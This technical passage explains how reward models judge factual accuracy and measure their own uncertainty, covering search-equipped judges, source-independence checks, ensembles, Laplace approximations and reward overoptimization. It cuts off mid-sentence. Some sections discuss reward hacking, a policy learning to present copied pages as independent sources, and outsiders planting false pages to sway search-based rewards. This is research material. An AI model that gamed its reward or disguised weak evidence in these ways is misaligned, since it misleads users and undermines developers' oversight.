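The rewards for confidence and abstention all require a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. For a short question, a verifier can compare the answer with a reference. Longer answers usually have no reference, so developers often rely on a reward model, which is itself a language model with gaps in its knowledge. If it never learned when the Alder Street bridge opened, it can't check the date, and its score will depend on other features, such as length, detail and structure.

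In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) had RM-R1, a reward model that reasons before it judges but can't look anything up, compare two answers about foreign influences on Romanian culture. It chose the answer with a numbered list because the list was clearer and more complete. Its explanation didn't mention whether any of the facts were right.

### How often reward models pick the accurate answer

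*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 475 questions from real users. Each question comes with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, and the reward model succeeds if it ranks the accurate one first. Random choice would score 25%. Some of the inaccurate answers contain ordinary mistakes by language models, and others come from models told to make subtle errors. The models below are all among the best on the full benchmark.

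| Model | Type | Accuracy on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5, 72B) | Language model as judge | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama-3.1, 8B) | Conventional reward model | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Language model as judge | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model as judge | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama-3.1, 8B) | Conventional reward model | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Language model as judge | 67.4% |

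Even the best model preferred an inaccurate answer on about one question in eight. The two Skywork models have the same size and base but differ by 15 points, so a small reward model can improve a lot without outside evidence. These scores date from 2025, and newer models may do better. The benchmark was still in use in June 2026, when *Beyond Rubrics* tested judge models on it.

To label each answer, Malik and colleagues had two language models judge it separately. They kept the answer only if the models agreed, and they did spot checks by hand. A label is still wrong if both models make the same mistake. *RM-Bench* (2024) had people check the answers, but its chat section has only 183 pairs, and every wrong answer in it contains errors inserted on purpose, which may differ from the mistakes a policy makes by itself.

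A higher score on *RewardBench 2* helps most when the reward model chooses among finished answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. Their average scores on *RewardBench 2* correlated strongly (0.87) with how well they picked, and the factual part correlated most strongly of the six parts.

The scores predicted training results much less well. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, those with overall scores from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced worse policies, mainly because they were built from a different starting model than the policy was. For example, reward models built on Llama Instruct did worse with a policy trained by the Tülu 3 recipe, although Llama Instruct and that policy derive from the same Llama base model. A developer therefore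 can't choose a reward model for training by its score alone.

### One pair of answers, with and without evidence

Suppose a user asks when the Alder Street bridge opened, and the policy writes two answers:

- **A:** "The Alder Street bridge opened in the spring of 1934, when the mayor led a parade across its three stone arches."
- **B:** "It opened in 1932."

The right year is 1932. A conventional reward model may score A higher because it is longer and more vivid. For example, if A scores 2.4 and B scores 1.6, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 69% probability that the false answer is preferred. If the developer uses this ranking for DPO, training will make the false date more likely.

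A reward model that can search detects that the answers disagree about the year, looks up the bridge, finds the town's page, which gives 1932, and scores both answers again. The last row of the table shows what could happen if the search instead found a page about a bridge that opened in 1934 on another town's Alder Street.

| Evidence | Score of A (false) | Score of B (true) | Preference for B |
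|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 1.6 | 31% |
| The town's page | 0.4 | 2.2 | 86% |
| A page about the wrong bridge | 2.6 | 0.8 | 14% |

The reward model does worse with the wrong page than it did from memory. The parade may also be invented, which a search for the date wouldn't show.

### Searching before judging

Reward models could use simple tools before OpenReward (October 2025). Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Li and colleagues that could, for example, check a date with a calendar. The answers in that method's training data averaged 49 tokens, while OpenReward judges answers that average about 580 tokens and can contain many claims.

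OpenReward reads a question and two answers, then decides whether to search Wikipedia, scientific papers on arXiv, or medical papers on PubMed. It adds the results to its context and can search again before picking an answer. It is instructed to stop searching after two failed attempts and judge without the missing evidence.

To train it, Hu and colleagues needed pairs of answers in which one was better. They had a language model write a question about a document. A model then answered the question twice, once with the document and once without. They treated the answer written with the document as the better one, so nobody had to label the pairs. This produced 27,000 training pairs.

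Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these pairs with GRPO. A correct choice scores 1 point, plus up to 0.5 for using a suitable search tool. A wrong choice scores 0, however well the model searched. Without the bonus, the model mostly stopped searching and guessed. When they gave the bonus even for wrong choices, the model searched far too much.

The test pairs came from the same process. These are average accuracies over encyclopedia, science and medical questions, where random choice would score 50%:

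| Judge | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 58.3% | 63.2% |
| RM-R1 (7B) | 54.2% | – |
| RM-R1, trained further on the same pairs | 68.0% | – |
| OpenReward (7B) | – | 91.3% |

The last two rows are the most useful to compare. Both models started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained on the same 27,000 pairs, so much of the 23-point difference probably comes from searching, although the rest of their training differed.

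The 91.3% is less clearly a measure of factual judgment, because Hu and colleagues didn't check the facts in the answers. On the medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro without search agreed with the labels only 36% of the time, well below chance. Either it favored some quality of the answers written from memory, or many of those answers were as good as the others.

The pairs can also contain clues. In one published example, an answer begins by noting that "the provided information" doesn't discuss the topic, which suggests that its writer lacked the right document. OpenReward searches the same kinds of collections that the questions came from, so it may also often find the exact document behind the better answer. It could then choose the answer that more closely resembles that document.

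OpenReward averaged 78.5% accuracy on two general benchmarks, RewardBench and PandaLM. RRM-7B, a reward model without search, scored 78.1% despite training on 420,000 pairs. Many comparisons in these benchmarks don't depend on obscure facts, so search helps less.

Hu and colleagues also used OpenReward to choose the preferred and rejected answers for DPO. The prompts and answers came from UltraFeedback, a public collection. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

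| Training | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 48.6% | 50.2% | 45.9% |
| DPO with pairs chosen by RM-R1 | 41.0% | 48.8% | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| DPO with pairs chosen by OpenReward | 43.3% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 48.0% |

The reported 4.57% improvement is relative and amounts to 2.1 percentage points. Most of it came from TruthfulQA, while TriviaQA, the most direct test of factual recall here, didn't improve. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 1.5 points on average, including 2.2 on TriviaQA. OpenReward led the original RM-R1 by 37 points on the test pairs, but by about one point in the trained policies.

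### Reading the documents behind the answer

If the policy answered from retrieved documents, the reward model can read those documents instead of searching. In *RAG-Reward*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a conventional reward model to do this. They collected answers from 12 language models to three kinds of task: answering questions from web pages, describing restaurants from structured data, and summarizing news articles. OpenAI's o3-mini compared the answers in pairs and judged them on hallucination, completeness, concision and, for the web questions, references to sources, with the most weight on the first two.

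After training on 35,000 pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with o3-mini's choices 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.9% for the best of ten existing reward models. The existing models apparently had the same documents in their prompts, so access to evidence isn't enough if a reward model hasn't learned to use it.

Some of that advantage may come from learning to match o3-mini's judgments. Human annotators agreed with o3-mini on 81% of a sample of 300 pairs, so a reward model that copied o3-mini perfectly would still often disagree with people. To test the effect on a policy, Zhang and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of 16 answers to each prompt and fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the chosen answers. People preferred the new model's answer in 66% of 150 comparisons. These preferences covered completeness and style as well as hallucination, so we can't tell from them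 how much accuracy improved.

### Pages that share an origin

The citation rewards described earlier use a prompted judge to decide whether the cited text supports a claim, but the judge doesn't check where the cited page got its information. Suppose an answer gives the bridge's date and cites the town's website, a newspaper and a travel blog. If the newspaper and the blog both copied the date from the website, the three supporting citations provide only one independent piece of evidence.

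If each source gives the wrong date 5% of the time, two independent sources will both be wrong at most 0.25% of the time, but two copies of one source will both be wrong 5% of the time.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward that takes this into account. A judge reads the question, all the retrieved pages and the answer, then runs up to six checks in order. It stops at the first failure and labels the answer with the number of the failed check.

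| Check | What the answer must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cite an existing, relevant page for a main claim |
| 2 | Cite at least two pages that support the claim |
| 3 | Have support from at least two separate origins |
| 4 | Acknowledge any real conflict among the pages |
| 5 | If the pages agree, keep to what they say; if they conflict, state which source says what |
| 6 | If the pages conflict, weigh their authority and date, or admit that the evidence can't settle the question |

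An answer that passes every check gets a label of 7. If the pages agree, the sixth check doesn't apply. The answer with three citations for the bridge's date gets a 3.

To find out how common such answers are, Zhao and colleagues audited 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant. All had already passed the service's own correctness check. Of these, 85 (33.2%) cited several pages that traced back to the same origin. Another 32 (12.5%) overlooked a conflict among the pages, and only a third passed every check in the audit. The data are mostly in Chinese and come from one service, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

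For a simple fact such as an opening date, the county's construction record may well be better evidence than newspaper reports. Yet an answer that cites only the record gets a label of 2, while one that cites two newspapers with separate reporting can get a 7.

### Training a small model to make the six checks

Real answers rarely reach the later checks, so they provide few examples of how to apply those checks. Zhao and colleagues therefore added documents to real search results and rewrote the answers so that each would fail at a chosen check or pass them all.

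At first, a simple rule based on date format, length and the absence of web clutter detected 90.5% of the added documents without flagging any of the original pages, so a model could have learned to spot planted documents instead of judging evidence. After Zhao and colleagues matched the added documents to the surrounding pages, the rule no longer detected any. They also found that about 81% of the answers written to fail the last check used emphatic language, so they rewrote this group in a neutral tone to keep the model from relying on wording.

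Gemini 3.1 Pro first confirmed the intended label of each benchmark case. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 then judged the cases independently, and human experts decided which to keep. The final set has 1,160 cases, and both later models agreed on 692 of them.

The reward model is Qwen3-4B. It was trained first on about 14,000 worked judgments by a larger Qwen model, then with GRPO, which rewarded correct verdicts on single checks. The table shows how often each model chose the correct label from seven options and how many tokens it wrote per judgment.

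| Model | Exact accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 38.3% | 3,725 |
| Qwen3-4B, worked judgments only | 54.7% | 2,931 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO only | 73.5% | 2,136 |
| Qwen3-4B, both | 83.9% | 2,105 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) | 75.9% | 6,939 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (320 billion parameters) | 86.6% | 13,437 |

The small model had an advantage over the larger models, which had no training on the task. Its training cases were constructed the same way as the benchmark, although with different questions. Still, the constructed cases clearly helped. When Zhao and colleagues trained the 4B model with GRPO on ordinary answers instead, its accuracy was 12.6 points lower.

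### Better grounding, with no test of truth

Zhao and colleagues then used the 4B model as the only source of reward for training Qwen3-8B. The policy received a question and a fixed set of retrieved pages and wrote only the answer. The reward for a label y was (y − 1)/6, so a label of 4 gave a reward of 0.5. After 200 training steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro used the same six checks to judge the policy's answers to 512 questions. The average label had risen from 2.83 to 4.19.

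| Label | Answers before training | Answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 186 | 20 |
| 2 | 42 | 4 |
| 3 | 123 | 172 |
| 4 | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | 53 | 123 |
| 6 | 20 | 33 |
| 7 | 25 | 50 |

The biggest change was in the first row, where the share of answers without a valid citation for their main claim fell from 36% before training to 4% afterwards. Among the answers that passed this check, the average rose from 3.9 to 4.3. By this calculation, about two thirds of the total gain came from more answers having a valid citation.

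The number of answers labelled 3 also rose, from 123 to 172, so more answers had several citations that share an origin. Zhao and colleagues found the same fault in the Yuanbao audit. This is still an improvement for an answer that previously had no citation, but a reader might now trust it more than the evidence justifies.

None of these labels measures truth. As with the citation rewards, an answer can get the maximum score by accurately repeating a mistake in its sources. Zhao and colleagues say that their reward should be used alongside a correctness check. They didn't include such a check in this training run or report whether the trained policy answered more questions correctly.

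The independent judge makes it less likely that the policy only exploited quirks of the 4B model, but it used the same criteria and could make some of the same mistakes. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe another check for inflated scores. If all the supporting pages available for a question come from one origin, no honest answer can get more than a 3. A higher label would mean that the judge made a mistake or that the policy had learned to present copies as independent sources. They explain how to separate out these questions but report no result, so the size of any inflation is unknown.

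### Telling the reward model what the policy knows

The policy's own answers provide another kind of evidence. If it gives four different dates when asked the same question repeatedly, it probably doesn't know the answer. Xue, Mi and colleagues (2024), in *UAlign*, pass this information to the reward model in four steps:

1. The policy answers each training question ten times, each time with a different example in the prompt.
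2. A program calculates the share of right answers, which Xue and colleagues call confidence, and the semantic entropy, which is higher when the answers differ more in meaning.
3. Two further models learn to predict these numbers from the question alone, since new questions have no reference answer.
4. The reward model receives the question, an answer and both numbers, and learns to predict whether the answer is right.

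Suppose the policy answers 1932 twice, 1934 five times and 1928 three times. Its confidence is 20% and its semantic entropy is 1.03. Both numbers are calculated for the question as a whole, so the reward model receives the same pair whether it is scoring 1932 or 1934. It can't use them to work out which date is right, but it can use them to infer that any given date is probably wrong, which may lower the score of a guess compared with a refusal. If all ten answers are wrong, the training data give "Sorry, I don't know" as the correct reply.

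Xue and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with PPO, using a reward model that received the two numbers, and compared the result with ordinary PPO, whose reward model didn't. A question counts as known if the policy answered it correctly at least once in ten tries. In the table, precision is the share of known questions that the policy answered correctly, and truthfulness is the share of all questions that were either known and answered correctly or unknown and refused. The first two columns average three datasets used in training, and the last two show LSQA, a multilingual question set that wasn't used in training.

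| Method | Precision | Truthfulness | Precision, LSQA | Truthfulness, LSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 65.6% | 40.3% | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| PPO without the numbers | 68.0% | 41.7% | 72.2% | 48.4% |
| UAlign | 70.7% | 43.7% | 79.6% | 55.9% |
| UAlign without entropy | 70.2% | 44.3% | 76.1% | 54.4% |
| UAlign without confidence | 67.5% | 41.0% | 74.3% | 52.1% |

UAlign beat ordinary PPO by 2 to 3 points on the familiar datasets and by more than 7 points on LSQA. The gap on LSQA was larger partly because ordinary PPO had made the model worse there. UAlign scored only 2 to 3 points above the untrained model on LSQA. Confidence accounted for most of the benefit. Entropy helped on LSQA but made little difference on the familiar datasets.

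The comparison doesn't isolate the reward model's effect, because UAlign also puts the two numbers in the policy's prompt. A policy with "20% confidence" in its prompt could learn to refuse more often even if the number had no effect on the reward model's scores. A fairer test would give the numbers to the policy in both runs and to the reward model in only one. The numbers also measure only the policy's uncertainty, so the reward model's uncertainty about its own scores needs a separate measurement.

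### Costs, failed searches and planted pages

A conventional reward model reads an answer once and returns a number. The six checks require up to six calls, each with the retrieved pages in the prompt. In Zhao and colleagues' run, the policy generated 512 answers per step for 200 steps, which required about 300,000 calls to the 4B model and occupied 8 of the 40 accelerators. At the token counts measured on the benchmark, the 4B model would generate about 216 million tokens during the run, while GLM-5.3-Flash would generate about 1.4 billion for an accuracy only 2.8 points higher. A developer can also reduce this computation by judging a fixed set of answers once and training with DPO, as Hu and colleagues did.

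Failed searches are harder to notice than high costs. Amatya and colleagues examined the reward from *KnowRL*, which looks up Wikipedia pages by title to check the facts in the policy's reasoning. Free-form questions don't come with a page title, so the fact-checking part of the reward gave the policy no useful signal on them. Training can still continue normally, and a developer who watches only the total reward may not see the problem.

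Old documents cause errors too. OpenReward searches a copy of Wikipedia from 2018, so it can't confirm that the Tokyo Olympics took place in 2021 and may prefer an answer that gives 2020, the year originally planned. Before training, a developer can look at a few hundred judgments and count how often the search found a page that settles the question. If the search rarely finds one, the reward model is still relying mostly on what it already learned.

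Evidence also lets outsiders influence the reward. Anyone who can publish a page the search will find can affect which answers the policy learns to give. Requiring independent sources helps when several sites copy one page, because the judge checks for matching text, identical figures and references to a common source. But the judge can check only what the pages contain. If someone publishes the same false date on two sites in different words and names no source, the pages may pass as independent, and an answer that repeats the date could receive a 7.

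## Measuring how unsure a reward model is

A reward model has to score answers even when a search finds nothing useful. The score looks the same whether the model learned from thousands of similar comparisons or from none.

Suppose a reward model predicts that people would choose each of two answers half the time. If the answers are a formal and a casual version of the same email, people may really be split, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. If the answers are about maritime law, which never came up in training, the 50% is only a guess, and the uncertainty is epistemic.

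A developer can separate the two by training several reward models on the same comparisons. If p is the probability each model gives that people will prefer the first answer, then

variance of the choice = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p across the models

The average of p(1 − p) estimates how much people disagree, and the variance of p estimates how much the models have yet to learn.

| Answers | Predictions of four models | Average | Disagreement among people | Lack of knowledge |
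|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Maritime law | 5%, 5%, 95%, 95% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.20 |

### Four reward models and two answers

A group of models used in this way is an ensemble. The developer takes the mean of its K scores as the reward, r, and their standard deviation as the uncertainty, u:

r = (r₁ + … + r_K) / K

u = √[Σ (r_k − r)² / (K − 1)]

interval = r − βu to r + βu

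The developer chooses β, and a larger β widens the intervals. *RewardUQ*, from ETH Zurich, counts a preference as confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap.

Suppose four members score the earlier answers about the Alder Street bridge. Answer A gives a false date, 1934, with vivid details, and answer B gives the right one, 1932.

| Member | A (false) | B (true) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
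| 1 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.56 | 0.44 | |
| Interval, β = 2 | 1.28 to 3.52 | 0.52 to 2.28 | |

The intervals overlap, so the preference for A is uncertain. The means alone give a 73% probability that people prefer A, but the gap in reward could be anywhere from −1 to 3, which puts that probability between 27% and 95%.

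If β were 0.5, the intervals would be 2.12 to 2.68 and 1.18 to 1.62, and the same scores would count as a confident preference for the false answer. Calling a reward model "confident" therefore means little without giving the value of β. Counting votes would be even more misleading, because all four members prefer A.

The members' scores also need a common zero point. Adding 2 to both of member 3's scores wouldn't change its preference, but it would raise the standard deviation for A from 0.56 to 1.50. The ETH Zurich researchers therefore penalize members during training if their scores drift away from zero.

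### Ensembles built on one model

Training, storing and running several complete reward models is expensive, so *RewardUQ* includes two cheaper kinds of ensemble:

- **Several heads.** One frozen language model converts the answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and 20 small networks each turn the embedding into a score. The large model runs only once per answer.
- **Several adapters.** Each of eight members adds its own small set of trainable weights throughout the language model. The members can then represent the answer differently, but the large model has to run once for each of them.

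Members trained on the same pairs could become nearly identical, so a second penalty keeps each member close to its own random starting weights. Training makes the members' scores more alike for answers similar to those in the training pairs. For other answers, the scores stay closer to their different starting points and so differ more.

Monte Carlo dropout gets several scores from a single network. Dropout switches off random parts of a network, normally only during training. The developer leaves it on during scoring and measures how much the score varies between random patterns. *RewardUQ* applies 20 patterns just before the output layer of a DPO policy used as a reward model. This method avoids training an ensemble, but the spread of scores depends on the dropout rate, which is the share of the network switched off. At a rate of zero, the scores would be identical even for an answer unlike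 anything in the training data.

Ensembles and dropout both aim to measure epistemic uncertainty. But when the members share a frozen language model, the spread of their scores reflects only uncertainty in the final scoring step, not uncertainty about whether the embedding represents the answer properly.

### How well the training pairs cover an answer

The Laplace approximation needs only one set of weights. It starts from a trained reward model whose last layer multiplies the embedding z by a list of weights to get the score. It then estimates how far those weights could move before they fit the training pairs much worse. The resulting uncertainty is

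u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers in a training pair. The factor w is largest for pairs where the model gives either answer a roughly even chance of being preferred, and λ encodes a prior assumption that the weights are small. The ETH Zurich researchers leave out w, so updating H takes less computation when new pairs arrive.

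Suppose the embedding has two numbers and λ is 1. In 100 training pairs, the answers differ by 1 in the first number and not at all in the second. H then has 101 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An answer with the embedding (1, 0) gets an uncertainty of 1/√101, or about 0.10, while one with (0, 1) gets 1. The second is about ten times as uncertain because the training pairs contained no information about how the second number affects the reward.

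Without w, people's choices don't affect H, so reversing every label in the training data would reverse the model's preferences but leave all its uncertainties unchanged. The method measures how well the training pairs cover an answer, and wrong labels would not raise its uncertainty estimates.

The approximation takes little extra computation. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) add it after training to a scoring layer with about 512 parameters, so H is a table of 512 by 512 numbers and the large language model stays unchanged. They use the uncertainty to decide which new comparisons to ask people for.

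### Predicting how much people disagree

A reward model can also treat the reward as random and output a mean and a variance for each answer. The variance is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, which can stay large however much training data the developer collects.

Pairwise labels are poorly suited to teaching this variance. A gap of 1 with no variance predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. A gap of 1.6 with a combined variance of 4 predicts about the same, so choices between those two answers can't show which gap and variance are right. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model trained with the usual Bradley-Terry loss can't measure uncertainty in human preferences, even if it has an output for the variance.

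They train on numerical ratings of the answers' qualities instead. If one answer gets ratings of 1 and 5 and another gets 3 and 3, both average 3, but the variances are 4 and 0. This requires ratings, which many preference datasets lack. To measure epistemic uncertainty as well, Lou and colleagues train several such models and compare their predictions, which again requires the extra compute of an ensemble.

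In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) also use ratings, but don't assume that the ratings follow a bell curve. Their reward model predicts a series of quantiles, such as the values below which 10%, 20% and 30% of ratings should fall, and uses the median as the score. They then join neighboring ranges until the intervals cover 90% of the ratings in a held-out set. This step, called conformal prediction, needs only one model but requires setting aside a fifth of the training data.

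Pan and colleagues treat a wide interval as a sign that the score is unreliable. A wide interval may also mean that raters disagree about a familiar kind of answer, in which case more data wouldn't narrow it. The 90% guarantee applies only to answers like those in the held-out set. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals may become unreliable if the policy's answers change a lot during training, which is when a developer would most want to know whether to trust the reward model's scores.

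### The Bayesian non-negative reward model

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, put both kinds of doubt into one model. The reward is a sum of factors:

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

Each θ measures how strongly a factor is present in the answer, and each Φ is that factor's weight across all answers. All are non-negative random variables, and the model's prior puts most of them near zero, so that a few factors explain each score.

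In this design, the randomness in θ represents the ambiguity of people's judgments about a particular answer, and the randomness in Φ the model's uncertainty about the importance of each factor. To predict a preference, the model averages the Bradley-Terry probability over θ and Φ.

Suppose an answer has three factors with strengths of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.5, and the third tracks length. With weights of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the reward is 0.40 + 0.90 + 0.15 = 1.45. If the weight on length could plausibly be 0.5, the reward could be 2.05. The interval for a long answer then partly reflects doubt about whether length should count. In practice, the factors come without labels, so a developer would have to work out what each one tracks.

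During training, a language model reads each answer and outputs two numbers per factor, which define a probability distribution for θ. Training rewards a good fit to people's choices and penalizes distributions that are far from the prior assumptions. The method needs only one large model and some random sampling.

The epistemic part is narrow, however, because Φ is a single list of weights shared by every answer. This part captures uncertainty about how much a factor such as length matters, but not about whether the language model has correctly identified the factors in an answer unlike its training data.

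### What *RewardUQ* compared

By 2026 developers had many such methods, but most studies had tested only one each. The ETH Zurich team compared four under the same conditions: several heads, several adapters, dropout on a DPO policy, and a linear output layer with the Laplace approximation. They started from Qwen3, a family of general-purpose language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. Other developers had built the Skywork models from Qwen3 and trained them on about 26 million preference pairs. Adapters and dropout needed so much computation that the team tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

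They trained every combination on three preference datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested the results on RewardBench. Each pair there leads to one of four outcomes, depending on whether the reward model agrees with the benchmark's label and whether the intervals overlap. The team combined these into a ranking score:

score = CR / (R + 0.2W) − CW / (W + 0.2R)

R and W are the numbers of right and wrong preferences, and CR and CW are how many of each are confident. The table applies the formula to three invented reward models, each right on 80 of 100 pairs.

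| Reward model | Confident, right | Unconfident, right | Confident, wrong | Unconfident, wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | 40 | 4 | 16 | 0.37 |
| Bold | 70 | 10 | 14 | 6 | 0.44 |
| No intervals | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.40 |

The cautious model has the lowest score, although 91% of its confident preferences are right, compared with 83% for the bold model. It even scores below a model that never expresses doubt. The researchers acknowledge that their score involves trade-offs that may not suit every use. A developer who mainly wants to avoid training on confident errors should count those errors directly.

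### Model size and starting point

The Laplace approximation scored highest in most settings, but it scored lower than the ensemble of heads when the training data came from UltraFeedback, the smallest of the three datasets. Model size and the choice of starting model had more effect than the method.

The starting model mattered most for the Laplace approximation and the ensemble of heads, because both leave the language model frozen and depend on its embeddings. With Qwen3, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which also train the language model. They improved greatly with Skywork, and the Skywork versions consistently preferred the right answer more often and more often did so with confidence.

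Part of the reason is probably that the Skywork models had already learned from 26 million preference pairs, about 95 times as many as the largest of the three datasets contains and about 420 times as many as the smallest. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of a suitable starting model with that of far more preference data. The intervals measure only how well the final pairs, a few hundred thousand at most, determine the last layer, so they don't include any error the model learned from the earlier pairs.

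Larger models were usually right more often, but each increase in size helped less. Their confident errors fell more slowly than their confident correct preferences rose.

Earlier studies mostly started from general-purpose models. If two studies used different starting models, one method's better results may be due to its starting model. A study that found frozen-model methods weak might have found them strong if it had started from a Skywork model.

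Pan and colleagues removed this problem by starting every method from the same Llama 3 reward model. For each method, they took the half of the test answers with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured the average squared error of the predicted ratings in that half. Lower error is better. The first row uses a random half.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
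| No uncertainty estimate | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Pan and colleagues' quantiles | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

Dropout and the ensemble performed about equally well on HelpSteer, but the ensemble was far better on UltraFeedback and dropout was better on PKU-SafeRLHF. As in *RewardUQ*, the ranking of the methods depended on the data. Pan and colleagues' own method came first on all three datasets, but the measure doesn't isolate the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Each method also predicts the ratings differently, so a method could do well through better predictions alone.

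### Checking the intervals

The probability interval in the bridge example, 27% to 95%, is useful only if the true frequency falls inside it. *RewardUQ* checks this with expected bound calibration error. The researchers group comparisons by their upper bound and count how often people chose the answer. If the upper bound is 80% in a group of 100 comparisons and people chose the answer 85 times, the error is 0.05. If they chose it 60 times, the error is 0, because 60% is below the bound. For lower bounds, there is an error only when the frequency falls below the bound.

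An interval from 0% to 100% always passes this test, so a low bound error is a good result only if the reward model also produces many confident preferences.

The team began tuning each method by keeping only settings with an ordinary calibration error (ECE) below 0.05 and a bound error below 0.01 on UltraFeedback. On RewardBench, ECE was typically below 0.10 and bound error below 0.04. According to the project's website, every configuration stayed within these limits, but the paper describes a sharp rise in bound error for the ensemble of heads built on the largest Qwen3 model. A developer who moves to a larger model should measure both errors again.

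These are averages over many prompts, so they can hide failures on individual prompts. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for rating a policy's reasoning often struggled to separate right from wrong reasoning on a single question, even when their overall calibration was good. Similarly, a reward model's intervals could be accurate on average but equally wide for every answer to a prompt. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, and equally wide intervals would not indicate which scores are more reliable.

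### Members that make the same mistake

Narrow intervals can also be wrong because the members of an ensemble have too much in common. Suppose their errors on an answer have a shared part with a standard deviation of 1.0 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.5. The spread among the members reveals only the individual part, so the ensemble gives its uncertainty as about 0.5. With four members, the mean score actually has a typical error of

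√(1.0² + 0.5²/4) = 1.03

With 20 members, it is still 1.01. Adding members averages out their individual errors but does nothing about the shared one.

Heads on a frozen language model are especially prone to this because they all receive the same embedding. If the embedding doesn't distinguish a bridge that opened in 1932 from one that opened in 1934, no head can score the right date higher. Adapters can change the embedding, but they start from the same pretrained knowledge and may have the same gaps. Members trained on the same pairs can also learn the same shortcuts. Duan and colleagues mention that reward models tend to overvalue superficial features such as length, phrasing and style. If every member has learned to favor vivid detail, they may all give the false answer about the bridge similarly high scores.

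Building the ensemble members from separately pretrained models should reduce the errors they share, but it takes much more compute. The members would still share the errors they learn from the same raters.

A developer can measure how often ensemble members make the same errors by testing them on pairs with known answers. If four members are each wrong on 20% of 500 pairs and their errors are independent, all four should be wrong together on about one pair (0.2⁴ × 500 = 0.8). If they are all wrong on 60 pairs, they share many of their errors, and their agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right than it would be if their errors were independent.

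### Certainty about a false preference

Even perfectly calibrated intervals would describe only what people prefer. If raters chose a plainly worded false answer over a hedged true one 70% of the time, 100,000 more such comparisons would narrow the reward model's interval around 70%. The model would then predict with more certainty that people prefer the false answer. The earlier tests that found reward models biased against hedging suggest this is a realistic danger.

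*RewardUQ* can't show how often a reward model confidently prefers a false answer, because it counts a preference as right when it agrees with the labels in RewardBench, whose four categories are chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. A developer can measure this by using questions with verified answers, always counting the true answer as the right choice, and sorting the model's preferences into the same four outcomes (confident or unsure, right or wrong). The open-source *RewardUQ* package makes this fairly easy, since it returns a score, a lower bound and an upper bound for each answer. Confident preferences for false answers are the ones to examine first, because the bounds don't mark them as uncertain.

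## Using reward uncertainty in training

An interval around a reward score affects the policy only if the developer uses it in training. The developer has to decide how much reward to give an answer whose score is high but uncertain.

### How scores rise while quality falls

Suppose a policy writes several equally good answers to a question, and the reward model's errors on them are random, with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest score exceeds the true quality by about 1.0 with 4 answers and by about 1.8 with 16. Choosing the highest score therefore partly means choosing the largest error. Reinforcement learning has the same effect over many updates.

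*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the stage at which raising the measured reward lowers the true one. To observe it, researchers need to know the true reward throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labeled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a second reward model, the proxy, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

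The gold score rose at first and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve with

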